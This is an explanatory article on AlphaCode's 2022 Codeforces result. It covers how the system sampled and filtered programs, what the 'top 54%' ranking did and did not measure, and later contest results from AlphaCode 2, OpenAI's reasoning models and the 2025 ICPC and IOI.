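# AlphaCode's 2022 programming contest result and the forecasts that followed it

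## How did AlphaCode solve programming contest problems?

AlphaCode is a computer system that writes programs to solve programming contest problems. Its language model, a neural network that generates text piece by piece, wrote up to a million candidate programs for each problem, and an automatic procedure then discarded nearly all of them. DeepMind, the artificial intelligence laboratory owned by Google's parent company, announced AlphaCode on 2 February 2022 in a blog post, *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022), and a preprint, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, by Li, Choi and colleagues (2022). *Science* published the paper on 8 December 2022. DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% of entrants in ten simulated contests, meaning that about 54.3% of entrants did better. Earlier systems had solved roughly 1 to 5% of such problems.

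### The contests

In competitive programming, entrants usually have about three hours to write programs that solve five to ten problems. Each problem statement contains a story, an exact description of the input and output, and one or more example tests, which are sample inputs with their correct outputs. Entrants send each program (a submission) to an automatic judge, a server that runs it on hidden tests. To pass, the program has to give the right output on every test, within limits on time and memory. Entrants learn whether they passed, though not always why they failed. Wrong submissions and slow solving carry penalties, and harder problems earn more points.

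DeepMind used problems from Codeforces, a contest website with more than 500,000 active users. Codeforces gives each contestant a rating, similar to an Elo rating in chess. After a contest, it also gives each problem a difficulty rating from 800 to 3500 and tags naming methods that may help solve it, such as "greedy" or "brute force".

*Backspace*, a Codeforces problem of medium difficulty (rated 1500), shows what entrants have to solve. The input is two strings of letters, s and t. Someone types s from left to right but can replace any keystroke with Backspace, which deletes the last remaining letter. The program must print YES if this can produce t, and NO otherwise. In the problem statement's examples, "ababa" can produce "ba" but not "bb". Trying every choice of keys would mean checking 2^n cases for n letters, or 32 for "ababa" and about 10^30 for a hundred letters. The time limit is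 two seconds, for inputs of up to 200,000 letters in total.

AlphaCode's program for *Backspace*, about 25 lines of Python, works from the ends of the two strings. If the last letters match, it drops both and moves on. If they differ, the last letter of s must be replaced with a Backspace, which also deletes the letter before it, so the program drops two letters from s. The answer is YES if the program matches all of t, and NO if s runs out first. Letters left over at the front of s don't change the answer, since Backspace does nothing on an empty line.

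The problem statement does not mention working backwards or dropping letters in pairs. Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, told DeepMind that he had been sceptical because even simple contest problems often require the entrant to invent the algorithm, which he called the most difficult part.

### Training

AlphaCode's model is a transformer, the standard design for language models. Its encoder reads the problem statement, and its decoder writes the program one token (a fragment of a word or code) at a time. Li and colleagues trained the model in five sizes, from 300 million to 41 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

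The models were pre-trained on 715.1 GB of public GitHub code in twelve programming languages, from a snapshot taken on 14 July 2021. The team cut each file at a random point, gave the encoder what came before the cut and trained the decoder to produce what came after. Nobody wrote rules of programming into the model. In a *Science* commentary quoted by GeekWire, J. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described this as the most surprising thing about AlphaCode.

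The team then fine-tuned the models for contests on CodeContests, a dataset it built with 13,328 training problems and hundreds of right and wrong human submissions for each. It split the data strictly by date because people post their solutions online after a contest, and a looser split would let answers leak into the training data. All training material was public by 14 July 2021, the 117 validation problems (used to tune the system) appeared between 15 July and 20 September, and the 165 test problems appeared later. To measure the leak, the team submitted one stored solution from every training problem to the validation problems. This solved 4.1% of them with a random split and none with the split by date.

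Contest problems have many correct solutions, and AlphaCode needed to find only one. But ordinary training raises the probability of every token in every human solution, following the gradient of log P(s), where P(s) is the probability the model already gives token s. The team used a variant of GOLD, which multiplies each token's gradient by a weight that grows with P(s). The weight was the square root of P(s), with a floor of 0.05. Training then concentrates on solutions the model can nearly write already and puts less emphasis on imitating the rest.

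AlphaCode also learned from incorrect human submissions. During fine-tuning, a line above each problem stated whether the accompanying program was correct. At contest time, AlphaCode was always given the line for a correct program.

### From a million samples to ten submissions

For each new problem, AlphaCode generates a very large number of complete candidate programs, half in Python and half in C++. Programs sampled from one model tend to resemble each other, so the system varies the prompt by putting a random difficulty rating and random tags above the problem statement. Li and colleagues show two programs for a problem about touring singers, one generated with a rating of 1200 and the other with a rating of 3100.

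The tags affect which programs the model writes. On *Gregor and Cryptography*, a problem about prime numbers, the model wrote 29 correct programs in 2,048 samples under the tag "number theory" and 9 under "brute force". Nobody knows the right tags during a contest, but this mattered little in a test with the 1-billion-parameter (1B) model. That model solved 13.5% of problems with new random tags for every sample, 13.3% with the true tags, and 11.9% with one random set reused for the whole problem.

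The system next runs every sample on the example tests and throws out those that fail. For the 41B model, an average of 0.73% pass. That leaves about 7,300 out of a million samples, but the contest setting allows only ten submissions. The pass rate varied widely by problem. On about 8% of the validation problems, none of a million samples passed, and only a little over a third of the problems had a pass rate clearly above zero. On problems where the model found a correct solution, the average pass rate was about twice as high, which leaves about 14,700 candidates out of a million.

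Many of the surviving programs are equivalent, and submitting ten equivalent programs would waste nine attempts, so AlphaCode groups programs by behaviour. A separate model, trained to write test inputs, reads the problem and produces 50 new inputs. The system runs up to 8,192 surviving programs on these inputs and clusters those with identical outputs. It doesn't need the correct outputs, which are unknown. It then submits one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, up to a total of ten. Li and colleagues suggest that cluster size is a good guide because correct programs behave alike, while incorrect ones can be wrong in many ways. In a news report carried by Portside, Kevin Ellis, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called submitting from different clusters the most innovative step.

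### How many problems it solved

Li and colleagues measured success as 10@k, the share of problems solved when the system draws k samples per problem and submits at most ten of them. Their best single model, which had 41 billion parameters and used clustering, solved 34.2% of the validation problems with a million samples per problem. It solved 29.6% of the test problems with 100,000 samples per problem, the most they drew for that set.

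| Samples per problem | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| 100,000 | 31.8% | 29.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 34.2% | not reported |

The solve rate rises roughly log-linearly with the number of samples, so each tenfold increase adds a similar number of percentage points. On the validation set, the first two increases added 5.2 and 5.6 points, but the last added only 2.4. These gains depend on filtering. When the team submitted ten samples at random without filtering, the solve rate stayed flat however many samples it drew.

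To find out which parts of the design mattered, the team started with a plain 1B-parameter model and added one feature at a time. One feature was masked language modelling, which trains the encoder to fill in hidden parts of the text. Another was tempering, which rescales the model's probabilities during training so that it does not fit the small contest dataset too closely.

| Feature added to the 1B model | 10@1k | 10@100k | 10@1M |
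|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 15.2% | 19.6% |
| Masked language modelling | 6.6% | 17.0% | 20.7% |
| Tempering | 7.7% | 18.7% | 21.9% |
| Random tags and ratings | 6.8% | 19.3% | 22.4% |
| Correct/incorrect labels | 10.6% | 20.2% | 23.2% |
| GOLD | 12.4% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| Clustering | 12.2% | 24.1% | 28.4% |

At 100,000 samples, the full set of features raised the solve rate from 15.2% to 24.1%, and no single feature accounts for most of that gain. Clustering made no difference at a thousand samples, when few candidates pass the filter, but added more than four points at a million. Pre-training mattered more than any of these features. At 100,000 samples, a 1B model solved 21.5% of problems with pre-training and 10.5% without it. Pre-training on mostly ordinary prose, with some code mixed in, still gave 21.2%.

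The solve rates on CodeContests are probably too high. Codeforces does not show its longer hidden tests, so the team made extra ones by altering existing inputs and keeping those on which 30 correct human programs agreed. It then inspected one accepted program for each of 50 problems that the 1B model had apparently solved. It found that 4% were wrong, and 46% were either wrong or too slow for the contest's limits. Another error lowers the solve rates, because about a quarter of the validation problems seem to allow several correct outputs and the team's judge accepted only one.

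The results by difficulty show the effect of accepting slow programs. On the test set, with 100,000 samples, the 41B model solved 69.5% of problems rated 800 to 1100, 20.6% of those rated 1600 to 1900 and none of the twelve rated 3200 or more. On the validation set, it apparently solved 31.6% of the hardest group. Li and colleagues attribute that figure to the tests accepting slow programs and to the group having only eight problems. The ranking against human entrants does not have this flaw because Codeforces itself judged those programs.

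### Could the method go further?

In *A short comment on AlphaCode*, Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, called the system astonishing but raised two difficulties with how it works. He compared it to monkeys typing *Hamlet*, saying that DeepMind had trained the monkeys remarkably well but still needed a great many of them. He thought it reasonable to expect the number of samples to grow exponentially with program length. If 20 lines take a million samples, then 200 lines, a standard assignment for a second-year student, might take 10^60. He added that nobody could be sure without testing it.

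That figure follows from the chance of getting each line right. One success in a million over 20 lines implies a chance of about one half per line. At that rate, a program ten times as long would be correct once in (10^6)^10, or 10^60, samples. But the result is extremely sensitive to the chance per line. At 0.9, a correct 200-line program would turn up about once in 1.4 billion samples, and at 0.99 about once in seven or eight. The argument is therefore strong against drawing more samples from the same model, but much weaker against improving the model.

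Li and colleagues concede that raising the solve rate by sampling alone takes exponentially more samples and soon requires too much computation. They also found that larger models gain more from each tenfold increase in samples. Without clustering, the 9B and 41B models both solved 16.9% of validation problems with a thousand samples. With a million, the 41B model led by 31.8% to 30.1%. That lead is small, and the team had stopped training the 41B model early for lack of resources. Neither result tests Davis's claim directly, because the paper does not report solve rates by program length. AlphaCode's output was also capped at 768 tokens, too few for a 200-line program of any complexity. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) later estimated that the successor needed about 100 samples to match what AlphaCode had achieved with a million.

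Davis also argued that AlphaCode relies on the example tests far more than human entrants, who could mostly manage without them, and that its success rate would fall by a factor of about 100 if they were removed. He is right that AlphaCode depends on them, as the flat curve without filtering shows. The factor of 100 fits the average submission, since the filter removes about 99% of samples, but it overstates the loss on easy problems. On one problem rated 900, about 12% of the 1B model's unfiltered samples were correct, so ten random submissions would include a correct one roughly 70% of the time. On hard problems, where correct samples are very rare, AlphaCode would almost always fail without the examples.

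In March 2022 Davis also suggested that a change of layout might break AlphaCode, since every problem he had looked at put the number of tests on the first line and the tests after it. Li and colleagues tried many alterations to the problem statements, but none of those they describe settles whether a different layout would break the system.

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, accepted most of these limits: the million candidates, the reliance on examples, the solve rate of about a third, and the artificial setting. But he thought critics who dwelt on them were missing the size of the advance since he was a student, 20 to 25 years earlier. He likened them to people complaining about the grammar of a dog that could hold conversations in English. He had worked through the singers problem himself, which requires the solver to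 recognize a system of linear equations in the story, find a shortcut for solving it, and handle several cases where no solution exists.

Aaronson and Davis disagree less than their tone suggests. Aaronson was judging how far AI had come, while Davis was judging how far it still had to go, and Aaronson later added a colleague's version of the exponential argument to his own post. They do disagree about the examples. In the discussion below the post, Aaronson argued that if programming came down to supplying some examples and a description in English, that would already be a huge change. Contest results do not show whether it does, because that depends on what software work involves. Shore, in *AlphaCode and the Future of Programming*, argued that algorithms and mathematics are a very small part of a programmer's job, and that most of it is working out what people want and expressing it in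 a form that is easy to change.

### Copying and the quality of the code

Because the data was split by date, AlphaCode could not have copied the answers themselves, but it could have reused large pieces of solutions to similar problems. To check for this, Li and colleagues took correct AlphaCode programs for 16 validation problems, 50 in C++ and 50 in Python, and found the longest stretch of text that each shared with the training data. They did the same with human solutions, which overlapped with the training data to a similar degree. AlphaCode's average was slightly higher, but very long matches were more common among the human solutions. About 3% of human solutions shared more than 600 characters with CodeContests, compared with less than 1% of AlphaCode's. Most of the shared text was routine code for reading the input. The team also examined 50 programs by hand and found no copied core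 logic.

Matching text in this way would miss an old algorithm rewritten with new variable names. Other experiments tested how closely the output follows the problem statement. In one, the task was to find the largest product of two neighbouring numbers in a list, and 17.1% of the 1B model's samples were correct. When the team changed "maximum" to "minimum" in the statement but still judged the samples against the original problem, the share fell to 0.1%. The drop would not have been so large if the model had only matched the general type of problem to a stock answer.

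*An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues, 2022) independently examines 44 AlphaCode programs from DeepMind's website, one in C++ and one in Python for each of 22 problems. It compares them with 31,736 human submissions to the same problems, scoring similarity from 0 to 1 by the runs of three consecutive tokens that two programs share. The closest human program scored 0.56 on average for C++ and 0.50 for Python. Four AlphaCode programs were identical to a human one, all on problems with the lowest difficulty rating, 800. The paper concludes that AlphaCode probably does not clone its training data directly but mixes pieces of many human programs.

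The similarity scores are weak evidence of copying. Some of the 22 problems, such as *Gregor and Cryptography*, come from the validation set and appeared after the training data ended, so AlphaCode cannot have seen the human answers to them. Short correct programs for an easy problem are also bound to look alike. The study doesn't report how closely human programs resemble each other, so it is hard to say whether 0.56 is high.

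To compare speed, Lertbanjongngam and colleagues ran each AlphaCode program and the most similar human program on inputs of the largest size the problem allowed. The human program was significantly faster for 11 of the 22 problems in C++ and 6 in Python. More than a third of AlphaCode's C++ programs, and 5 of the 22 in Python, failed to finish within five seconds. One AlphaCode program used over 8 GB of memory, while the human program used less than 2 MB. The researchers attributed the slowness to needless nested loops on hard problems, though three of the slow C++ programs were for easy problems, rated 800. The sample is small, and the researchers had to construct the large inputs themselves because Codeforces does not release its own. Still, the result agrees with DeepMind's inspection of its own dataset, where nearly half of the accepted programs were wrong or too slow. AlphaCode filtered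 programs on example tests, which are short enough for slow programs to pass.

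## What did the "top 54%" ranking measure?

The ranking estimates where AlphaCode would have finished in ten contests that were already over. DeepMind took every Codeforces contest from 1 to 28 December 2021 with more than 5,000 entrants, ran AlphaCode on the problems and submitted its programs to Codeforces for judging. It then scored the programs as if they had been submitted during each contest, and found where that score would have placed on the official scoreboard. On average, 54.3% of entrants did better.

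### How the team replayed the contests

Because slow solving carries a penalty, Li and colleagues had to simulate how long AlphaCode would take. They assumed that 7,500 of Google's TPU chips, processors built for neural networks, would draw samples throughout the contest. They treated every contest as two hours long, though some ran slightly longer. The system in this test combined the 41B and 9B models.

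For each problem, AlphaCode submitted its programs in three batches: one program, then five, then the rest of its ten. It sent the batches when the number of samples that had passed the example tests reached 0.5%, 5% and 100% of the number normally used for clustering. If too few samples had passed, it sent the batch at a fixed time instead. Judging by the submission times in the paper, the fixed times were 12, 60 and 108 minutes, and the team added two minutes for clustering. On an easy problem, where many samples pass, AlphaCode could therefore submit a correct program after two or three minutes.

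The team ran the procedure three times and submitted the programs through three Codeforces accounts. It lacked the computing power to train new models or draw new samples for the second and third runs, so it shuffled the samples from the first run, generated new inputs for clustering and changed the random choice of a program from each cluster. The three runs averaged 60.3%, 50.8% and 51.9%, and the published 54.3% is their mean. The results differed by up to 9.5 points even though all three runs used the same samples. New samples or newly trained models might have widened that range.

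### What AlphaCode solved

The ranking is based on very few solved problems. With ten submissions allowed per problem, AlphaCode solved 15 problems in the first run, 18 in the second and 17 in the third, an average of 1.7 per contest. Across the three runs it solved 19 different problems, 16 of which had a difficulty rating of 1100 or less. It solved the hardest of them, rated 1700, in all three runs.

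The percentages below are the shares of entrants who did better than AlphaCode. Besides their estimate, Li and colleagues calculated a best and worst case by giving AlphaCode's correct programs the smallest and largest possible time penalties.

| Contest number | Problems solved in each run | Smallest time penalty | Estimate | Largest time penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1623 | 2, 2, 2 | 20.6% | 20.9% | 55.3% |
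| 1591 | 2, 2, 2 | 43.5% | 44.3% | 74.5% |
| 1608 | 1, 1, 1 | 43.6% | 46.3% | 95.7% |
| 1619 | 2, 2, 2 | 47.1% | 47.3% | 88.1% |
| 1618 | 3, 4, 3 | 32.2% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| 1615 | 1, 1, 1 | 60.5% | 62.4% | 90.4% |
| 1620 | 1, 2, 1 | 54.0% | 63.3% | 75.1% |
| 1613 | 1, 2, 2 | 59.8% | 66.1% | 75.0% |
| 1622 | 1, 1, 2 | 57.5% | 66.2% | 81.6% |
| 1617 | 1, 1, 1 | 65.1% | 73.9% | 82.3% |
| Average | 1.7 | 48.4% | 54.3% | 77.2% |

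AlphaCode's rank in Contest 1608 depended heavily on speed. It solved one easy problem, rated 800, in two minutes on its first attempt, which placed it ahead of more than half the field. If it had submitted the same program at the last moment, 95.7% of entrants would have finished ahead of it. About half of all entrants therefore had scores between these two results.

Wrong submissions could matter just as much. In contest 1615, AlphaCode solved the same single problem in every run. In the second and third runs its first submission was correct, and it ranked at 47.2% and 48.9%. In the first run it made four wrong submissions before the correct one and ranked at 91.2%. Minimizing the time penalty did not improve that figure, so the wrong submissions account for the worse ranking.

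DeepMind described the result as "about the level of the median competitor". That is slightly generous, since the median entrant would rank at 50%, but ten contests are too few to establish a difference of four points. The evidence supports only a rank somewhere near the middle of the field. The contest averages vary so much that the standard error of their mean is about five points, and without contest 1623 the average would be 58.0%.

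Li and colleagues also tested AlphaCode without the limit of ten submissions per problem, as Codeforces rules allow. Its average ranking was then 48.8%, with 28.8 submissions for each problem solved. Some discussions from February 2022 quote 49.7% instead. Removing the limit improved the ranking by roughly two and a half points, because the team tried this only in the second and third runs, which averaged about 51% with the limit. Comparing 48.8% with the overall 54.3% overstates the gain, since the overall figure includes the first run, which went worse.

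Most of the extra problems AlphaCode solved this way were easy. It made 345 wrong submissions before solving one problem rated 800, and 359 before solving one rated 900. In the contest with the 900-rated problem, it had solved a harder one, rated 1200, in every run. It solved the hardest extra problem, rated 1800, after 91 wrong submissions.

### The rating of 1238 and the "top 28%"

Li and colleagues used the same contest placings to estimate a Codeforces rating. For each of AlphaCode's three runs, they treated it as a new contestant and updated its rating after each of the ten contests in date order. The three final ratings averaged 1238. The team, not Codeforces, calculated these ratings, using its own copy of the rating formula. When tested on other contestants, the copy came within 15 points of their official ratings.

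AlphaCode's rating of 1238 was higher than the ratings of 72% of users who had entered at least one contest in the previous six months. The claim that AlphaCode was in the top 28% comes from this comparison. That sounds far better than the top 54.3%, but both figures describe the same performance.

The two figures differ because they count people differently. A contest ranking includes everyone who entered that contest, so a person who enters every week is counted each time. The rating comparison counts each recent user once, including those who tried only one contest. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger contestants compete more often, which would make the typical contest field stronger than the list of recent users.

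They offer this as a hypothesis, without figures on how often people enter. If the 28% of users with higher ratings make up 54.3% of a typical field, each of them must be about three times as likely to enter a given contest as a user with a lower rating. That is plausible on a site with weekly contests, where a regular might enter twenty in six months and a casual visitor one. Some of the gap could also arise because a rating based on only ten contests still depends partly on its starting value.

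The 54.3% figure is the right one for judging how AlphaCode would do in a contest. The 28% figure is its ranking among everyone who had recently tried one, however briefly.

### Objections to the simulation

Many contest entrants who solve two problems in two hours could solve more in a week, so the contest ranks them partly by speed. AlphaCode's speed depended on how many chips DeepMind assumed it would run on, so its time penalty was a modelling choice. More chips would have made it faster without improving the model. Li and colleagues present their best and worst cases, 48.4% and 77.2%, as showing how much the ranking depends on the number of chips.

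Their estimate is much closer to the best case. They explain that both people and AlphaCode usually submit solutions early in a contest, especially to easy problems. That is reasonable for a system with 7,500 chips. The worst case changes only the submission time of each correct program and keeps the same set of solved problems, so it doesn't forecast the result for a system with far fewer chips. With fewer chips, AlphaCode would also have drawn fewer samples and probably solved fewer problems.

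A second group of objections arises because AlphaCode did not compete live. In some contests, entrants can earn points by hacking, which means finding inputs that break other people's programs. AlphaCode did no hacking, but it got an earlier warning when a program failed on an unusual input, whereas a live entrant might have learned of the fault only after a rival found it. Li and colleagues consider this a minor advantage because only some contests include hacking and it is rarely decisive.

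A more significant consequence, in their view, was that the team could use human solutions when filtering AlphaCode's programs. Some problems have several correct outputs, but the example in the statement shows only one, so the filter could discard correct programs that gave another. To avoid this, the team replaced such example outputs with the ones that human solutions most often produced. A live entrant could not have done this, because those solutions did not exist until people submitted them. Davis, after hearing from two members of the team, also noted that the filter relied on successful human submissions in these cases.

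Li and colleagues call this a "slight advantage", but it affected about five of the 23 problems that AlphaCode solved in at least one run, with or without the submission limit. AlphaCode might have solved some of the five anyway. Still, it solved so few problems per contest that one more or less could change its ranking a lot. In contest 1618, it ranked at 32.1% in the run where it solved four problems and at 62.3% in the two where it solved three. Li and colleagues give no ranking with the original examples, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

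### What contestants found

On the day of the announcement, Codeforces user Una_Shem posted the news on the site and named the three accounts. Contestants began to read and test the programs in the comments. One submitted seven programs that DeepMind's demonstration website marked as correct to Codeforces and reported that only one passed. Another replied that this more or less invalidated the paper.

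As a third contestant pointed out, the failed resubmissions don't affect the 54.3% ranking. It used the official Codeforces verdicts, whereas the demonstration website relied on the tests in DeepMind's own dataset, which accept many slow programs. The failures are good reason not to take the website's labels at face value.

Several commenters also wrongly thought that AlphaCode's program for *Backspace* must be too slow, because it repeatedly removes the first item of a long list, and Python then has to shift all the others. A strong contestant resubmitted the program, and it finished within the time limit.

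Another commenter advised readers to be skeptical of the rating because AlphaCode probably had no time penalty and could submit up to ten completely different programs until one passed. A reply correctly noted that AlphaCode did have a time penalty. It could submit up to ten programs, but human entrants may also try again, and AlphaCode received the usual penalty for each wrong attempt. It needed an average of only 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. Unlike a person, who usually repairs a faulty program, AlphaCode submitted another of its guesses.

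AlphaCode solved none of the problems rated above 2000 in these contests, and the most revealing comments were about its attempts at them. One contestant found that its program for *Quadratic Set* contained fixed answers for small cases and did something apparently random for the rest. Its program for *Permutation and Queries* did what the task asked, but it followed the instructions literally, which took too long. A reply attributed the odd programs to the filter. When no sample solves a hard problem, the filter leaves only programs that happen to reproduce the example outputs, sometimes by simply printing them.

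The ranking hardly reflects these failures, because mid-ranked contestants don't solve such problems either. Two contestants with the same score may therefore differ greatly in what they could do with more time or practice. Yujia Li told GeekWire in December 2022 that there was a "massive gap" between AlphaCode and the top programmers, who solve more than 90% of problems with a single submission. AlphaCode solved around 30% with ten submissions, and Li said the remaining problems were much harder than those it could already solve.

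### From "median competitor" to "average programmer"

AlphaCode was ranked against people who had chosen to spend their free time on algorithm puzzles, a group that Li and colleagues describe as small and self-selected. The results for contest 1608 suggest that many were beginners at contests, and Mirzayanov accordingly compared AlphaCode to "a promising new competitor". But an experienced software engineer who has never practised for contests might well finish below many of the contestants. Nobody tested a representative group of programmers on these problems, so there is no way to convert 54.3% into a rank among programmers in general.

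The Verge, a technology news site, said in its headline that AlphaCode was as good as an average human programmer. Slashdot, a site that collects technology news, repeated the headline and part of the article, which placed AlphaCode in the top 54 percent of "human coders". The article also warned that contest problems might not represent the work of an average coder. ExtremeTech's version, which survives in APH Networks' *DeepMind Builds AI That Codes as Well as the Average Human Programmer*, had the same claim in its headline. Davis pointed out at the time that DeepMind had not made this claim.

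These headlines broadened DeepMind's claim from people who enter contests to programmers in general, and from contest problems to programming as a whole. GeekWire's wording in December was better on the second point, saying that AlphaCode could keep up with the average human coder "in standardized programming contests". A news report on the *Science* paper, which Slashdot excerpted, correctly said that AlphaCode outperformed 45.7% of programmers in the contests. But it also said that DeepMind had entered AlphaCode into online competitions, wrongly suggesting that it had competed live.

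DeepMind's wording left some room for that last mistake. The original preprint's abstract, copied in the TensorFlow forum post *AlphaCode: competition-level code generation*, said the team had evaluated AlphaCode "on recent programming competitions". A later version says "in simulated evaluations on recent programming competitions". The blog post explained that DeepMind had simulated taking part and called the rank an estimate, but referred to a ranking in "real-world programming competitions". It also mentioned that companies use such contests for recruitment, which may have encouraged readers to see the result as a measure of professional skill.

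TechTalks' *What DeepMind's AlphaCode is and isn't* (2022) explains why that inference works for people and fails for AlphaCode. A person who does well in contests has usually studied for years and learned to write simpler programs, find faults and think abstractly about problems. The contest does not test all of these skills, but an employer can reasonably assume that a successful contestant has them. AlphaCode reached its score in a different way, so the score is weak evidence of its other abilities. The article compares it to Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at chess and Go but could do nothing else.

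The argument shows that the ranking is no evidence of general programming ability, but it would take a different test to show that AlphaCode lacked such ability. Hendler (2023), in *Understanding the limits of AI coding*, a letter to *Science*, summarized the journal's own articles on AlphaCode as explaining that such a system could handle small problems like those in tests for computing students, but was far from useful for applications with millions of lines of code, such as word processors.

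Mirzayanov told ITMO.NEWS, a university news site, that contests suit this kind of research because they supply a formal task, examples and automatic assessment. He did not expect such systems to replace people in complex industrial work, where he thought they would become assistants for routine tasks.

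## When did AI catch up with the best human programmers?

AI systems overtook the best human contestants between September 2025 and August 2026. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved more problems than any university team at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). Another OpenAI system won both finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, in July 2026. In August 2026, an NVIDIA system outscored the top contestant at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. All these contests supplied an exact problem statement and an automatic judge, which ordinary software work often lacks.

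### AlphaCode 2

Google DeepMind announced AlphaCode 2 in December 2023. The company reported that the system solved 43% of the problems in a set of Codeforces contests, compared with 25% for AlphaCode. It also estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of entrants, whereas AlphaCode had done better than about 46%.

The technical report described the test only briefly. Codeforces user Chilli, who posts on Twitter as cHHillee, worked out the details from public submission records, finding the test accounts by the pattern in their names, usually an animal. Chilli isolated one run by its starting time, noted which problems it solved and after how many wrong submissions, and looked up how human contestants with the same score had performed. Over 11 of the 12 contests in the test, the run solved 43% of the problems and earned a rating of about 1630, roughly 400 points more than AlphaCode.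 Google DeepMind had placed AlphaCode 2 between the Codeforces ranks of Expert, which starts at 1600, and Candidate Master, which starts at 1900, and Chilli's figure is near the bottom of the Expert range.

Part of that rating came from speed. In one contest AlphaCode 2 performed at a level of 2196, although contestants down to 1640 had solved the same problems. It solved only five problems rated above 1600, one of them rated 3200. It also failed to solve a problem rated 1200 in every run, and Chilli guessed that the problem's example tests gave the filter too little information. Davis had pointed out the same weakness in the first AlphaCode.

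Chilli also questioned the choice of contests. Eleven of the 12 were Division 2 contests, which Codeforces runs for lower-rated contestants. The newest dated from June, although the team did most of its testing in October and November, and the set skipped some contests in between. One contest lost its rated status halfway through, so many entrants probably stopped trying. That would make AlphaCode 2 look better, but only in that contest. None of this proves that the team picked favourable contests.

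Because the test used old contests, answers might also have leaked into the training data. Other Codeforces users noticed that AlphaCode 2's program for the problem rated 3200 closely resembled the published model solution. A member of the team replied that they had taken great care to keep test problems out of the training data, and that AlphaCode 2 solved nearly 100% of the problems it had trained on. It solved only 43% of the test problems, which is good evidence against a widespread leak but can't rule out a leak of one problem. Several users asked for a live test instead.

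### How o1 and o3 replaced hand-built selection

The next large gains came from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared its models o1 and o3 with GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training. It simulated contests from Division 1, the harder Codeforces division, from December 2023 and 2024, all held after the models' training data ended.

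| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi (o1 with extra training on code) | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, filtered on example tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

OpenAI used one set of contests and one method, so these ratings can be compared with one another, but they are harder to compare with ratings from other tests. DeepMind's estimate of 1238 put AlphaCode above 72% of recent users, while OpenAI puts a slightly higher rating, 1258, at only the 62nd percentile. The two companies must have compared their systems with different groups of people, or with users of the same site at different times. AlphaCode 2 and o1 have similar ratings, but AlphaCode 2 faced mostly Division 2 problems and o1 Division 1. The gain of about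 1,050 points from o1 to o3 is too large for such differences to matter much.

OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 IOI, where contestants have ten hours over two days to solve six problems. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks, and allows up to 50 submissions. The system chose what to submit using a more elaborate version of AlphaCode's procedure. For each subtask, it generated 10,000 programs and clustered them by behaviour. It ranked the clusters using a learned estimate of program quality and penalties for failed tests, then submitted programs from the best clusters, starting with the hardest subtasks.

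o1-ioi competed live under the contestants' time and submission limits and scored 213 of 600 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Choosing its 50 submissions per problem at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added 57 points. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection procedure, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The system had generated many correct programs that the selection procedure missed.

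With o3, OpenAI dropped the clustering, drew 1,024 answers to each problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. This scored 395.64 on the same problems. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work. On problems where a correct answer is hard to verify, it often writes a slow program that tries every possibility, then compares its outputs with those of the fast program it plans to submit. AlphaCode's designers had to build their checks around the model, whereas o3 did much of its checking before it gave an answer.

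OpenAI presents this as evidence that reinforcement learning alone can reach such a level. But the system generated about a thousand answers per problem and had 50 chances to be right, so a single answer from o3 might have scored much lower. OpenAI ran the test after the contest, though it reports that the model's training data ended before the problems appeared.

### The contests of 2025

OpenAI returned to the IOI in 2025 and scored higher than all but five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). It entered an online track for AI systems, with the same time limit and 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI didn't train a model specifically for the contest. It used several general reasoning models and chose among their programs using another model and a simple rule.

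In 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat an OpenAI model in a different kind of contest, the heuristic division of AtCoder's World Tour Finals. Contestants in this division spend hours improving their score on one open-ended problem, and the final lasted ten hours. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the margin as about 9.5%. The model finished second, ahead of the other 11 finalists. The finals also have an algorithm division, which asks for exact solutions, but OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter it, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

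At the ICPC World Finals in Baku on 4 September 2025, 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. Each team has three members and one computer, and a solution counts only if it passes every hidden test. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the final scoreboard (ICPC, 2025) shows St. Petersburg State University first with 11 and the University of Tokyo second with ten.

VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI* quotes a statement from OpenAI that it competed in an on-site AI track with the same time limit and judge as the teams. Its first submission was correct for 11 problems, and the last problem took nine submissions. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main public model, solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the other one and chose which solutions to submit. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about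 AI, adds that the models could run their code but had no internet access.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think took part remotely, starting ten minutes after the teams. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that it solved ten problems in a combined 677 minutes. That would have put it second, ahead of Tokyo, which solved ten in 1,116 minutes. Gemini solved Problem C, which no team solved, in less than half an hour. Problem C must also have been the one that took OpenAI nine submissions, since The Decoder reports that no human team solved that one and the winners solved every problem but C.

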